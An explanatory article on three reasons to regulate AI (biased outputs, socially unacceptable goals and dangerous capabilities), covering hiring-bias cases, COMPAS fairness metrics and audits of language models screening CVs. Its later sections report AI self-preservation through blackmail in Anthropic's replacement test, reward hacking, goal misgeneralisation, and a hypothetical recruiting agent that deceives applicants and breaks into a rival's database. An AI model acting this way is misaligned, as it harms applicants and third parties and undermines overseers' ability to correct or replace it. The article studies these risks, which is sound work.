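# Unacceptable goals, dangerous capabilities and bias as reasons to regulate AI

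## Three reasons to regulate AI

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through laws, testing duties, licences and liability rules for the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them. Some rules, such as a duty to test a system before selling it, apply before any harm occurs, while liability rules apply afterwards, when an injured person sues. People who call for regulation often have different problems in mind. Some object that AI systems treat groups of people unfairly. Others fear that a system will pursue goals that society rejects, or that it will have capabilities that are dangerous whoever uses them, such as breaking into computer networks.

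Unacceptable goals, dangerous capabilities and bias are separable problems, though public debate tends to group them together as "AI risk". One hypothetical product is enough to show the differences.

### One product, three complaints

Suppose a software company sells an AI recruiting agent, a program that takes steps on its own as well as answering questions. It reads job applications, ranks them, rejects the weakest, and writes to the remaining applicants about the job. It can also search the internet and write and run computer code. An employer with two hundred vacancies buys it, and people start complaining within a year.

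The employer's records show that the agent rejected applicants over 40 far more often than younger applicants with the same qualifications. Nobody told the agent to do this. It learned the preference from the firm's past hiring decisions, in which managers had favored younger applicants. The complaint here is about the system's output, meaning its decisions.

A new employee then complains that the agent lied to her. When she asked about night shifts, it said they were rare, although the rota in its files showed one every week. It gave similar answers to applicants of every age and background, because applicants who hear the truth tend to withdraw, leaving the vacancy open. No group has done worse than another. The objection is to the agent's goal, which is to fill vacancies whether or not applicants know what they are accepting.

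Meanwhile, a security researcher discovers that the agent can, if asked, find a weakness in a rival firm's recruitment database and copy the records. Her complaint is about this capability, even though the agent has never used it and no one has yet lost anything.

Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. The software company could retrain the agent to reject older and younger applicants at the same rate, but the agent would still mislead both groups. If the company made the agent honest, it could still break into databases. If engineers removed that ability, the agent would still reject applicants over 40 at a higher rate than younger ones.

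Complaints about biased AI output have already reached the courts. The National Law Review's *When Artificial Intelligence Discriminates* describes *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in a California federal court in 2023 against a company that supplies hiring software. Mobley, who is Black and over 40, alleges that employers using Workday's tools rejected him every time he applied, sometimes within minutes. Workday responds that employers make the final decision. A judge has let key claims proceed, but IBTimes UK's *Is AI Rejecting Your CV Because of Your Age or Race?* notes that this is not a finding that Workday discriminated. Mondaq's *Harper v. Sirius XM* covers a Michigan case in which Arshon Harper says that a broadcaster rejected him for roughly 150 positions. He alleges that its screening tool scored applicants on factors such as home zip code and school, which can stand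 in for race. The court has made no factual findings in that case either.

### Terms

Mobley sued the company that made the tool, and Harper sued the company that used it. The difference matters throughout AI regulation. A *developer* builds an AI system, and a *deployer* uses it on or for other people, as the employer does with the recruiting agent.

Systems also differ in breadth. A *task-specific system* does one defined job, such as scoring loan applications. A *general-purpose model* learns from broad data and can serve many uses that its developer did not choose. Products often combine the two. The recruiting company probably adapted a model sold by a larger company instead of training its own, which would mean three firms contributed to the rejection letter: the larger company, the recruiting company and the employer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham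 and colleagues, 2026) treats the general-purpose developer, the specialized developer and the deployer as separate actors in its analysis of who should answer for a risk. In the example, the age bias came from the employer's hiring records, and even a simple program that scores CVs could easily be biased. Such a program could not attack a network, however. The ability to break into databases most likely came with the general-purpose model, and the recruiting company may never have known about it.

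The three concerns themselves need definitions that hold beyond recruitment.

A *biased output* is a decision, score or text from an AI system that systematically disadvantages a group of people without justification. A hiring tool that screens out people without a driving licence disadvantages a group, but this is justified if the job is driving a van. Researchers have proposed several measures of fairness for deciding when a disadvantage counts as bias, and these measures can conflict.

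A *socially unacceptable goal* is an aim that an AI system acts on and that society would reject, whether a person gave it that aim or it came out of training. The employer might have told the agent to mislead applicants, or the agent might have arrived at the tactic because training rewarded filled vacancies. Either way the applicant hears the same lie. (A system can do exactly what its operator wants and still disregard everyone else it affects, which is the difference between direct and social alignment.)

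A *dangerous capability* is an ability of an AI model that could cause large-scale harm if a person, or the system itself, used it. An agent that can raid a rival's database could cause harm on that scale, even if a single raid does not. Software is easy to copy, every customer of the recruiting company has the same agent, and a program that can get into a recruiter's records may well get into a hospital's. Testers have to work to find out what a model can do and how much it adds to what an attacker could already do.

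### What it means for software to have a goal

For the purposes of regulation, an AI system has a goal if its behaviour steers towards an outcome and keeps doing so as circumstances change. This definition describes a pattern of behaviour and does not imply that the system is conscious or has an inner life.

The recruiting agent shows how to check for the pattern. It misdescribes the hours when night shifts put an applicant off, exaggerates the salary when the pay is the obstacle, and stops exaggerating once someone accepts the job. Its statements vary, but they all serve to fill vacancies. A faulty agent might instead get the hours wrong at random and frighten off as many applicants as it attracts. An employer should stop using that agent, but its errors don't systematically help to fill vacancies.

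*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a public catalogue from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), makes the same distinction. It lists false statements that a system generates inadvertently under one entry and conflicts between AI goals and human goals under another. A third entry, on AI welfare, covers whether AI systems might have experiences such as pleasure and pain. One can therefore ask what goals a system pursues without first deciding whether it feels anything. The catalogue also sorts risks by intent. It classes a risk as intentional when it is "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*), and applies that wording to both people and AI systems.

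A weakness of the definition is that the same behaviour can fit several goals. An agent that misleads applicants might be steering towards filled vacancies, the hiring manager's approval, or merely keeping the conversation going. To distinguish these goals, a tester has to find or construct situations where they call for different actions. Identifying what an agent was steering towards therefore requires experiments, whereas a table of its decisions is enough to show that it rejected too many older applicants.

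### Harm to people who did not agree to it

The employer can read the contract for the recruiting agent, try the agent out, and cancel if it disappoints. Applicants can do none of this, and people whose records are in the rival's database have never dealt with the agent. All three complaints therefore concern harm to people who did not agree to bear it, and this is the shared reason to regulate. A contract between developer and deployer does little to protect outsiders, since neither party pays for their losses unless a law requires it. Economists call such harm an externality.

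Applying for a job is only weak consent to the employer's way of choosing. Many applicants do not know that software is screening them, and those who do know have few other places to apply, since about 88% of companies already use some form of AI in candidate screening, according to a 2025 World Economic Forum figure cited by the National Law Review.

Saeri and colleagues offer evidence that AI risks generally fall on people other than those who cause them. In late 2025 they surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons, and may revise their answers in later rounds. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how vulnerable different actors were to 24 AI risks and how responsible each was for addressing them. For nearly every risk, the median vulnerability of users and of affected members of the public was 4 or 5.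 Affected members of the public scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility on most risks. Developers of general-purpose models scored 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly all risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did so on most.

These are the opinions of a particular group. Some participants volunteered, 79% came from Europe or North America, and people who study AI risk may well worry about it more than others do. Saeri and colleagues also say that disagreement over responsibility is largely about values, so more data would not settle it. The gap between who is harmed and who is responsible also exists outside AI. Passengers suffer when an aircraft fails, while engineers and regulators answer for its safety. In aviation, though, mandatory standards and liability push the responsible parties to take care, and Saeri and colleagues consider the equivalents for AI to be new or missing.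 Their survey is a good reason to have rules of some kind, but legislators cannot use it to decide whether to audit hiring decisions, restrict what an agent may pursue, or test a model for its ability to attack networks.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The division between biased outputs, unacceptable goals and dangerous capabilities also appears outside the recruiting example. The MIT repository, probably the broadest attempt to combine existing lists of AI risks into one scheme, has a separate entry for each.

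Slattery and colleagues compiled the AI Risk Repository from other people's lists of risks. Their searches in 2024 found 17,288 distinct records. They used software to rank the records by likely relevance and screened 7,945, stopping when relevant papers no longer appeared. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Expert recommendations, which continued until December 2025, added another 31, for a total of 74 documents containing 1,725 risks.

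The team started with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, then repeatedly tried to fit every risk into it and revised it where risks did not fit. The original taxonomy had six areas, including discrimination. None of them properly covered problems of AI system safety, so the team added a seventh domain, which contains the entries on goals and dangerous capabilities. The finished scheme has 24 entries across the seven domains.

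Entry 1.1, on unfair discrimination, covers "unequal treatment of individuals or groups by AI", often based on race or gender, that leads to unfair outcomes. Entry 7.1 covers AI systems that "act in conflict with ethical standards or human goals or values", especially those of designers or users. The mention of ethical standards matters for the recruiting agent because its lies may suit its user, the employer. Entry 7.2 covers systems with "capabilities that increase their potential to cause mass harm", including deception, weapons development and cyber-offence. The harm may come from a malicious person, a misaligned system or a plain failure.

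Bias also turns up in entry 1.3, on systems that work less well for some groups. If the recruiting agent held interviews by telephone and misheard applicants with certain accents, the problem would belong there. Documents name the four entries at very different rates:

| Entry | Share of all risks | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 6% | 63% |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | 1% | 16% |
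| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 7% | 49% |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 5% | 26% |

The percentages show what authors have written about, which is a poor guide to how serious each problem is. They also count some authors more than once. Weidinger, for example, is first author of three of the 74 documents. Each category is well established on its own, but in Slattery and colleagues' coding, only nine documents cover all three (entries 1.1, 7.1 and 7.2).

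Literature on catastrophic risk often leaves bias out. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews several schemes for classifying these risks. One divides them into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks; another separates accidents and misuse by malicious actors from AI systems that pursue goals at odds with human values. Like the MIT repository, these schemes separate what people do with AI from the goals AI systems pursue. But the review finds the choice of categories "fairly subjective", and the same caution applies to the repository. A single reviewer coded each risk, and no one outside the team has yet tested whether others would sort the risks the same way.

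Others have nonetheless used the scheme. The AI Incident Database includes an older version, with 23 entries, among its taxonomies. Saeri and colleagues had their experts rate each of the current 24, so they had to distinguish dangerous capabilities from a neighbouring entry on cyberattacks and weapons. The cyberattack entry, they decided, requires a person to use the AI as a weapon, whereas a dangerous capability could do harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. If a thief sends the recruiting agent into a rival's database, the attack therefore falls under cyberattacks, and the agent's ability to get in falls under dangerous capabilities. They concede that the two entries overlap in practice.

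Goals and capabilities are even harder to separate, and the repository's wording on how they relate is inconsistent. In entry 7.1 of the published paper, misaligned behaviour leads to the use of dangerous capabilities, with the system using deception or manipulation to reach a bad goal. On the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website, misaligned behaviour instead "may result from AI using dangerous capabilities".

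## How biased outputs arise and are measured

Suppose the employer with two hundred vacancies abandons the recruiting agent and buys a task-specific system that only scores CVs. Its developers collect thousands of past applications, label each one with its outcome, and run software that finds which features of an application are associated with a good outcome. The finished program uses those features to score new applications. Bias can enter at any of these steps, and also when the employer uses the program.

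### How a CV-scoring program becomes biased

Developers must first decide what a good outcome is. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. Poorer people often live further from the city centre, so traffic and bad public transport make them late more often. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, this definition puts them at a disadvantage even when they do better work than their colleagues.

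The past applications may also be unrepresentative. A program trained on few applications from people over 50 has little basis for scoring them. Hiring records also show only how the people the employer hired turned out, not how those it rejected would have done. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a similar fault in crime data. If police officers have concentrated on certain neighbourhoods, their records overstate crime there relative to other places. A program trained on those records can send more officers to the same neighbourhoods, where they then record more crime.

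Labels can carry past prejudice into a program. In the 1980s, a British medical school developed a program to sort applicants, based on admission files from earlier years. The program discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds, apparently because the staff who chose students in those years had done the same. The recruiting agent's preference for younger applicants has the same cause.

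Deleting age, sex and race from the files rarely solves the problem, since other details act as proxies that indirectly reveal the deleted trait. A graduation date gives away an applicant's age, and Harper's complaint against Sirius XM concerns home zip codes and schools. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models on anonymised CVs with one added line naming a university alumni network. Naming historically Black institutions (Howard or Morehouse) on some CVs and mostly White ones (Georgetown or Emory) on others was enough to produce racial bias in the models' decisions. These universities also differ in prestige, but the bias shrank when Karvonen and Marks suppressed the models' internal representation of race, so prestige is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Developers can't simply delete every proxy,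 because many also carry relevant information, as years of experience do when they indicate skill as well as age.

A program that works well on the people it was designed for can still mislead when an organisation uses it on others. One example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, estimated that 61.2% of men rated high-risk in Broward County, Florida, reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with the same rating. A judge who read the rating the same way for both would overestimate the danger from women. The maker offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

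### Selection rates, error rates and predictive value

Whatever the cause of a bias, auditors look for it by comparing results between groups. The simplest comparison uses selection rates, the share of each group that gets through:

selection-rate ratio = selection rate of the protected group ÷ selection rate of the majority group

Disparate impact occurs when a rule or tool that looks neutral burdens one protected group more than another. A protected group shares a trait covered by discrimination law, such as race, sex or age. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) sets out the "four-fifths rule" that American regulators use to detect disparate impact. The rule requires no evidence about anyone's intentions. It compares two groups by dividing the lower selection rate by the higher. A ratio below 0.8 is initial evidence of adverse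 impact, and the employer then has to show that its selection method relates to the job. If a CV-screening program passes 30 of every 100 younger applicants and 18 of every 100 older ones, the ratio is 0.6 and the program fails the test.

Selection rates take no account of who was suited to the job. An auditor who wants to include that has to know how people actually turned out, which is easier for a tool like COMPAS than for a hiring program. Some of the people COMPAS flags as likely to reoffend go on to do so (true positives, TP) and others do not (false positives, FP). Among those it does not flag, some reoffend anyway (false negatives, FN) and the rest do not (true negatives, TN). Three rates follow from these counts:

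| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | Share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN ÷ (FN + TP) | Share of reoffenders whom the tool misses |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | Share of flagged people who do reoffend |

The *equal error rates* standard requires the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) to each be the same in every group, so that an innocent person's chance of being flagged does not depend on race. The *equal predictive value* standard requires the positive predictive value (PPV) to be the same in every group, so that a flag is equally reliable whoever receives it. Both seem like minimum requirements for a fair tool.

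### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives defendants a score from 1 to 10, drawing on a questionnaire that most of them answer when police book them into jail. Broward County mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica obtained two years of scores through a public records request, matched them to later arrests, and published its findings in May 2016. ProPublica treated any score above 4 as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

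| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that the tool was biased. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to have received a medium or high score, while White reoffenders were more likely than Black reoffenders to have received a low score.

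Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that the right test was predictive value, which was about the same for both races. Academic critics led by Flores added that the scores were calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate regardless of race. Others objected to ProPublica's cut-off and preferred to count only scores above 7. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the data and found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated and had equal predictive value at cut-offs of 4 and above, as its defenders said. But its error rates differed by race at every cut-off, including 7.

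ProPublica also made a mistake in assembling its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the mistake raised the two-year reoffending rate for all defendants from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and predictive values in the table are therefore unreliable, but the correction barely changes the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica based its argument.

### Why equal predictive value and equal error rates conflict

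Both sides had described the tool correctly. Chouldechova showed that their standards cannot both hold when the groups have different base rates, the base rate *p* being the share of a group that actually reoffends. The four quantities are tied together by an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p/(1 − p) is the number of reoffenders for each non-reoffender, (1 − PPV)/PPV is the number of wrong flags for each correct one, and 1 − FNR is the share of reoffenders that the tool flags.

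A hypothetical tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 500 people will reoffend, a base rate of 50%. The tool misses 40% of them and correctly flags the other 300. Since 60% of its flags are right, those 300 correct flags come with 200 wrong ones. The other 500 people in group A will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40%.

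In group B, only 300 people will reoffend, a base rate of 30%. The tool correctly flags 180 of them and, with the same predictive value as in group A, wrongly flags 120 others. Those 120 are about 17% of the 700 people in group B who will not reoffend. A person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B, although the tool is equally reliable in both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders.

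Engineers can change where the inequality falls. They might flag fewer people in group A until its false positive rate drops to match group B's 17%. If predictive value stays at 0.6, the tool then misses 74% of group A's reoffenders, against 40% of group B's. They might instead set the false positive and false negative rates at 40% in both groups, but a flag in group B would then be right only 39% of the time. A more accurate tool narrows the gap because it makes fewer wrong flags, but the gap closes only if the tool makes no wrong flags or the base rates are equal. Chouldechova notes that other researchers reached similar results at about the same time. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found the same conflict, and Kleinberg and colleagues showed that calibrated scores cannot also have the same average for reoffenders in each group and the same average for non-reoffenders in each group.

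Base rates account for most of the COMPAS gap in false positives. If the identity for Black defendants used the White base rate, with their other figures unchanged, their false positive rate would fall from 45% to 27%, close to the White rate of 23%. This does not settle whether the tool was fair, because ProPublica and Northpointe both counted arrests as reoffending. If police arrest Black people more readily than White people for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from prejudiced labels, and neither side's test would detect it.

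Someone therefore has to decide which errors matter most, which depends on what happens to the people a tool flags. Chouldechova considers a policy that adds a fixed amount to a sentence for a high-risk rating. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the races equals that amount times the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and an extra 12 months, Black defendants in this group would serve about 2.6 months longer on average. If a high-risk rating brings extra support instead of punishment, the people harmed are those the tool misses. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates are well suited to employment and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

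### Language models that screen job applicants

COMPAS uses much the same questions for every defendant and always predicts the same kinds of outcome. An employer can now use a general-purpose language model to screen job applicants, giving it instructions in ordinary text, known as a prompt. Since nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed, researchers usually cannot calculate error rates. Instead, they borrow a method from labour economics and submit applications that are identical except for the name. In a well-known experiment of this kind from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent CVs to real employers, and CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

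In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran such a test on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 American entry-level job adverts and wrote four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

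The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, approved White names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names. An earlier field experiment at 108 large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models with results for sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

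Most of these gaps would easily pass the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of candidates, so its 2-point race gap gives a ratio of about 0.98. But the fewer candidates a model approves, the smaller the gap needed to break the rule. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, approved only a quarter of candidates, so its 5.8-point gap gives men a ratio of about 0.79, just under the 0.8 threshold.

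Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training, which aims to make models behave acceptably, first reversed the bias and then reduced it. They did not test that explanation, and they included only one model released before 2024. Averages by race can also hide differences within a group. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe a 2025 study of more than 360,000 randomised CVs, in which An and colleagues found that leading models scored Black men lower and Black women higher.

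A more recent experiment found no clear racial or sex bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 names on each of 12 profiles in each field and asked the models to rate applicants from 1 to 5, to accept or reject them, or to rank four at a time. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the racial gap in acceptances was 0.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. The models rated profiles with Black names about 0.05 points higher on the five-point scale.

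To check that their method could detect a bias, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the ranking data. The method reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest. In the hiring rankings, they could rule out a penalty as large as the one reported in earlier work on charitable aid, but they could not rule it out in the lending or triage rankings.

They also found that the design of a test can produce effects as large as the bias it is meant to measure. When four applicants had identical files under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. The models did the same when the applicants differed only in a hobby, so the ties are not evidence about race in particular. When asked the purpose of these openly racial comparisons, a model described 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised other comparisons by varying the applicants'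 qualifications. In these, the applicant listed first gained about a tenth of a place, an effect at least comparable to any difference by race or sex. A side experiment with reworded prompts at first seemed to show a sizeable penalty against Black names, but the apparent penalty arose because the Black names in that batch had been assigned to weaker applications.

A hiring system can score perfectly on a name test and still have a disparate impact, because real applicants differ in more than their names. A model that marks down career breaks would give the same score to two CVs that differed only in name, but it would still reject more mothers. An employer would discover this only by comparing selection rates among its actual applicants.

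### Why the prompt changes the result

Karvonen and Marks made the test more realistic and found much larger gaps than Gao and colleagues did. They started with simple prompts, on which earlier researchers had removed bias by telling the model not to discriminate. They kept those instructions but added a company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Models that had seemed fair now showed gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The models explained their decisions with neutral-sounding reasons that gave no hint of the bias.

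Other wording can push results in the opposite direction. Kitahara and Yamaguchi gave six small, freely downloadable models job adverts and candidates, with each candidate's sex or race stated explicitly in the prompt. When adverts used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", the models recommended jobs less strongly to women; more cooperative wording partly reversed this effect. The phrases "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style" lowered the scores of non-White candidates. The racial effects were large, between 0.65 and 0.76 on a scale where 0 means no difference between two sets of scores and 1 means no overlap. However, these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and an explicit label signals sex or race more obviously than a name does.

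The bias a test measures depends on how the prompt signals a person's group, for example by name or by dialect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, who ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different signals of the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways, so the measured bias could be larger, smaller or reversed. A test that uses names may therefore miss a bias that dialect would reveal.

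A general-purpose language model is more sensitive to such details than a CV-scoring program, which applies the same scoring rule to a fixed set of inputs. The language model computes its answer from the entire prompt, including the instructions, the advert and the company description as well as the application. It has also learned many associations between race, sex, jobs and companies from its training text. Changing the text around the application changes which of these associations affect the answer. In practice, each new prompt therefore creates a slightly different screening rule, and a bias figure applies only to the prompt and context in which it was measured.

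A model that is fair in one use is also not necessarily fair in another. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 12 datasets and scored their fairness from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored 0.68 on recruitment and only 0.10 on one of the mental health datasets. A developer can test common uses of its model, but not the job advert and instructions that a particular employer will write next year. The employer can test those if it has enough applicants to compare.

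Human review is a weak substitute for testing. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened CVs with help from simulated AI that had racial preferences. Participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the models' internal activity. They located the patterns that corresponded to race and sex and shifted them to a neutral midpoint while the model was running. This reduced the gaps to under 2.5% in every setting they tried, and usually to under 1%, with only a small loss of general ability in most models. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, which an employer that rents a commercial model over the internet does not normally have.

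## How an AI system comes to pursue a goal society rejects

If an AI recruiting agent lies about night shifts, the remedy depends on whether the employer ordered the lies or training produced them. An employer who ordered them could stop them immediately but doesn't want to. If training produced them against the employer's wishes, the employer may not know about them and could not easily remove them, because another company trained the software.

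### Obedient systems that harm third parties

People who call an AI system "aligned" often don't say whose wishes it follows. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two meanings. A system has *direct alignment* if it does what its operator wants, whatever the effect on others. It has *social alignment* if it also respects the interests of everyone it affects.

In their example, a man called Mark builds software that recommends posts on a social network, with the goal of keeping users engaged. It succeeds, but it also polarises users' politics. If the polarisation dismays Mark, he has given the software too narrow a goal, and direct alignment has failed. If he learns of the polarisation and carries on, the software is doing what he wants, and social alignment has failed. An inspector who examined only the software could not tell these cases apart. The difference matters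 to a regulator because Mark has his own reasons to fix the problem only if the polarisation dismays him.

A perfectly obedient system can harm third parties because the person instructing it does not bear their losses. Korinek and Balwit give the examples of software that spies on people, tricks consumers into buying things, or unfairly rejects applicants for jobs and loans. Greater obedience makes such cases worse, since a more obedient agent will also lie more reliably when its operator wants it to. Some operators will intend the harm. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), a consensus paper by 25 researchers, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warn that malicious people could deliberately build undesirable goals into highly autonomous systems.

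A system can be socially aligned even if it harms some people. Korinek and Balwit think that a system that creates a great deal of value but displaces some jobs may well be worth having, provided that society would accept the trade. They say social misalignment arises either when an operator breaks an existing norm, which the authorities then need to enforce, or when AI creates a new kind of harm that no existing norm covers, so that somebody has to write one.

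### Who decides what is unacceptable

Writing a norm is hard when people disagree about what they want. Suppose a legislature is considering three rules for recruiting agents. Under rule A, the agent must volunteer the drawbacks of a job. Under rule B, it must disclose them if an applicant asks. Rule C leaves the matter to the employer. A third of voters prefer A to B and B to C, another third prefer B to C and C to A, and the rest prefer C to A and A to B. Two thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever rule the legislature picks, a majority would prefer another.

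The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem with majority voting in 1785. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no method of combining people's rankings that meets a few modest conditions can guarantee a consistent result, unless one person dictates it. A developer therefore cannot look up society's complete preferences and program them in. Korinek and Balwit add that even a well-meaning developer who acts on a mistaken idea of what society wants becomes a kind of dictator.

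One proposed solution is to use only the rankings on which people generally agree. Almost everyone thinks it is better to save lives than not to, and better not to discriminate actively against minorities. Under this definition, a system is socially misaligned only when its choice contradicts one of these shared rankings. Human rights similarly fix certain entitlements and leave other choices open. Where people disagree, they may still agree to leave the choice to the operator, as they do when companies compete. A system that wins customers from a rival harms the rival without breaking any shared norm. Other questions remain contentious until political institutions settle them, which in most of the world happens country by country.

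Requiring unanimity makes the category of socially unacceptable goals narrower than the phrase suggests. Lying to job applicants about their hours and breaking into another company's servers clearly belong in it. Korinek and Balwit's polarising recommender is a harder case, because people disagree about how much polarisation is too much and whether a company should be responsible for it. Regulators could settle more cases by requiring only near-universal agreement, but they would then override whoever disagrees.

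### How training produces an aim that nobody chose

Developers usually train a language model to predict text and then refine it with rewards. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After many attempts, the model becomes good at whatever earns a high score.

Bengio and colleagues point out that the score usually fails to capture everything its designers intended. The recruiting company wanted to fill vacancies with willing and well-informed employees, but it scored the agent on filled vacancies because those are easy to count. Lying about night shifts raised the agent's score.

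A small flaw in how a model is scored can spread unintended behavior. According to The Deep Feed's *OpenAI traces goblin quirk in GPT-5 models to personality training feedback loop* (2026), OpenAI had rewarded its models for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward happened to give higher scores to answers containing metaphors about creatures, and several versions of GPT-5 began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often, which nobody at OpenAI had intended. This was hardly a goal, but the habit entered training data used more widely and carried over from one version to the next.

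*Reward hacking* is when a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, concluded that models that cheated in this way recognised that they were going against the user's intentions, rather than misunderstanding the task. It based this conclusion on the reasoning the models wrote out before they acted.

In 2022, Korinek and Balwit described three steps in giving an AI system a goal: working out what one wants, conveying it to the system, and having the system turn it into the right actions. They expected the second step to be difficult because AI systems lacked the common sense to resolve ambiguities. In their example, a man tells his phone at 11 p.m. to "call Jon", and it rings his boss instead of his brother Jonathan. In the cases METR studied, however, the instruction was conveyed successfully but the system did not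 turn it into the right actions, so a developer could not have prevented the failure by wording the request more clearly.

Bengio and colleagues describe another way training can go wrong, even when the scores are sound. Training never covers every situation a system will meet, so a system may behave well throughout training and then pursue an undesirable goal in a new situation. Suppose that every hiring manager who scored the recruiting agent knew the job well and approved only shortlists of suitable people. An agent that sought suitable candidates would have earned the same scores as one that sought the manager's approval, so training could not have distinguished them. If the agent learned to seek approval and then works for a manager who approves of anyone from his old university, it fills the shortlist with his fellow graduates. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Repeating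 the tests used in training would not reveal it, because the agent passed them all.

### Why different aims can lead to the same steps

A regulator cannot predict from either kind of failure which aim a system will have. According to an influential argument, this matters less than it seems, because the same intermediate steps are useful for many different aims. An agent that fills vacancies and one that trades shares could both achieve more with extra money, computing power and access to other systems, and neither could achieve anything after being switched off. Writers on AI safety call steps such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown *instrumental goals*. Bengio and colleagues suggest that future systems with undesirable goals could win people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers, and copy themselves onto other servers so that nobody could stop them. If the argument is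 right, even an agent with a fairly dull aim could be dangerous.

A system might not take these steps even though they would be useful. It may not be able to plan that far ahead. The steps may also not be worth the effort, since an agent that needs to fill one vacancy by Friday has little to gain from amassing money. Developers can train a system to avoid the steps, although that training may fail in new situations as well. A system would have reason to resist shutdown only if its aim depended on that particular copy of the system continuing to run.

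Bengio and colleagues write cautiously about what future systems "could" do and acknowledge that researchers disagree about how extreme risks arise. They also describe how people could lose control even if AI systems had no instrumental goals. AI systems may become so much faster and cheaper than people that companies and governments hand over important decisions to them to keep up with competitors.

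### Blackmail in a laboratory test

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models would harm someone to avoid being replaced. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes the company's description of an early version, in which researchers gave Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4, access to emails implying that an engineer was having an affair and would soon replace the model with another system. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair.

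Anthropic then tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several companies, this time with a company executive as the target. The scenario closed off gentler options: it told the models that other decision-makers were unavailable and would not change their minds. Nobody told the models to threaten anyone. Fortune (2025) gives these blackmail rates:

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
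| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
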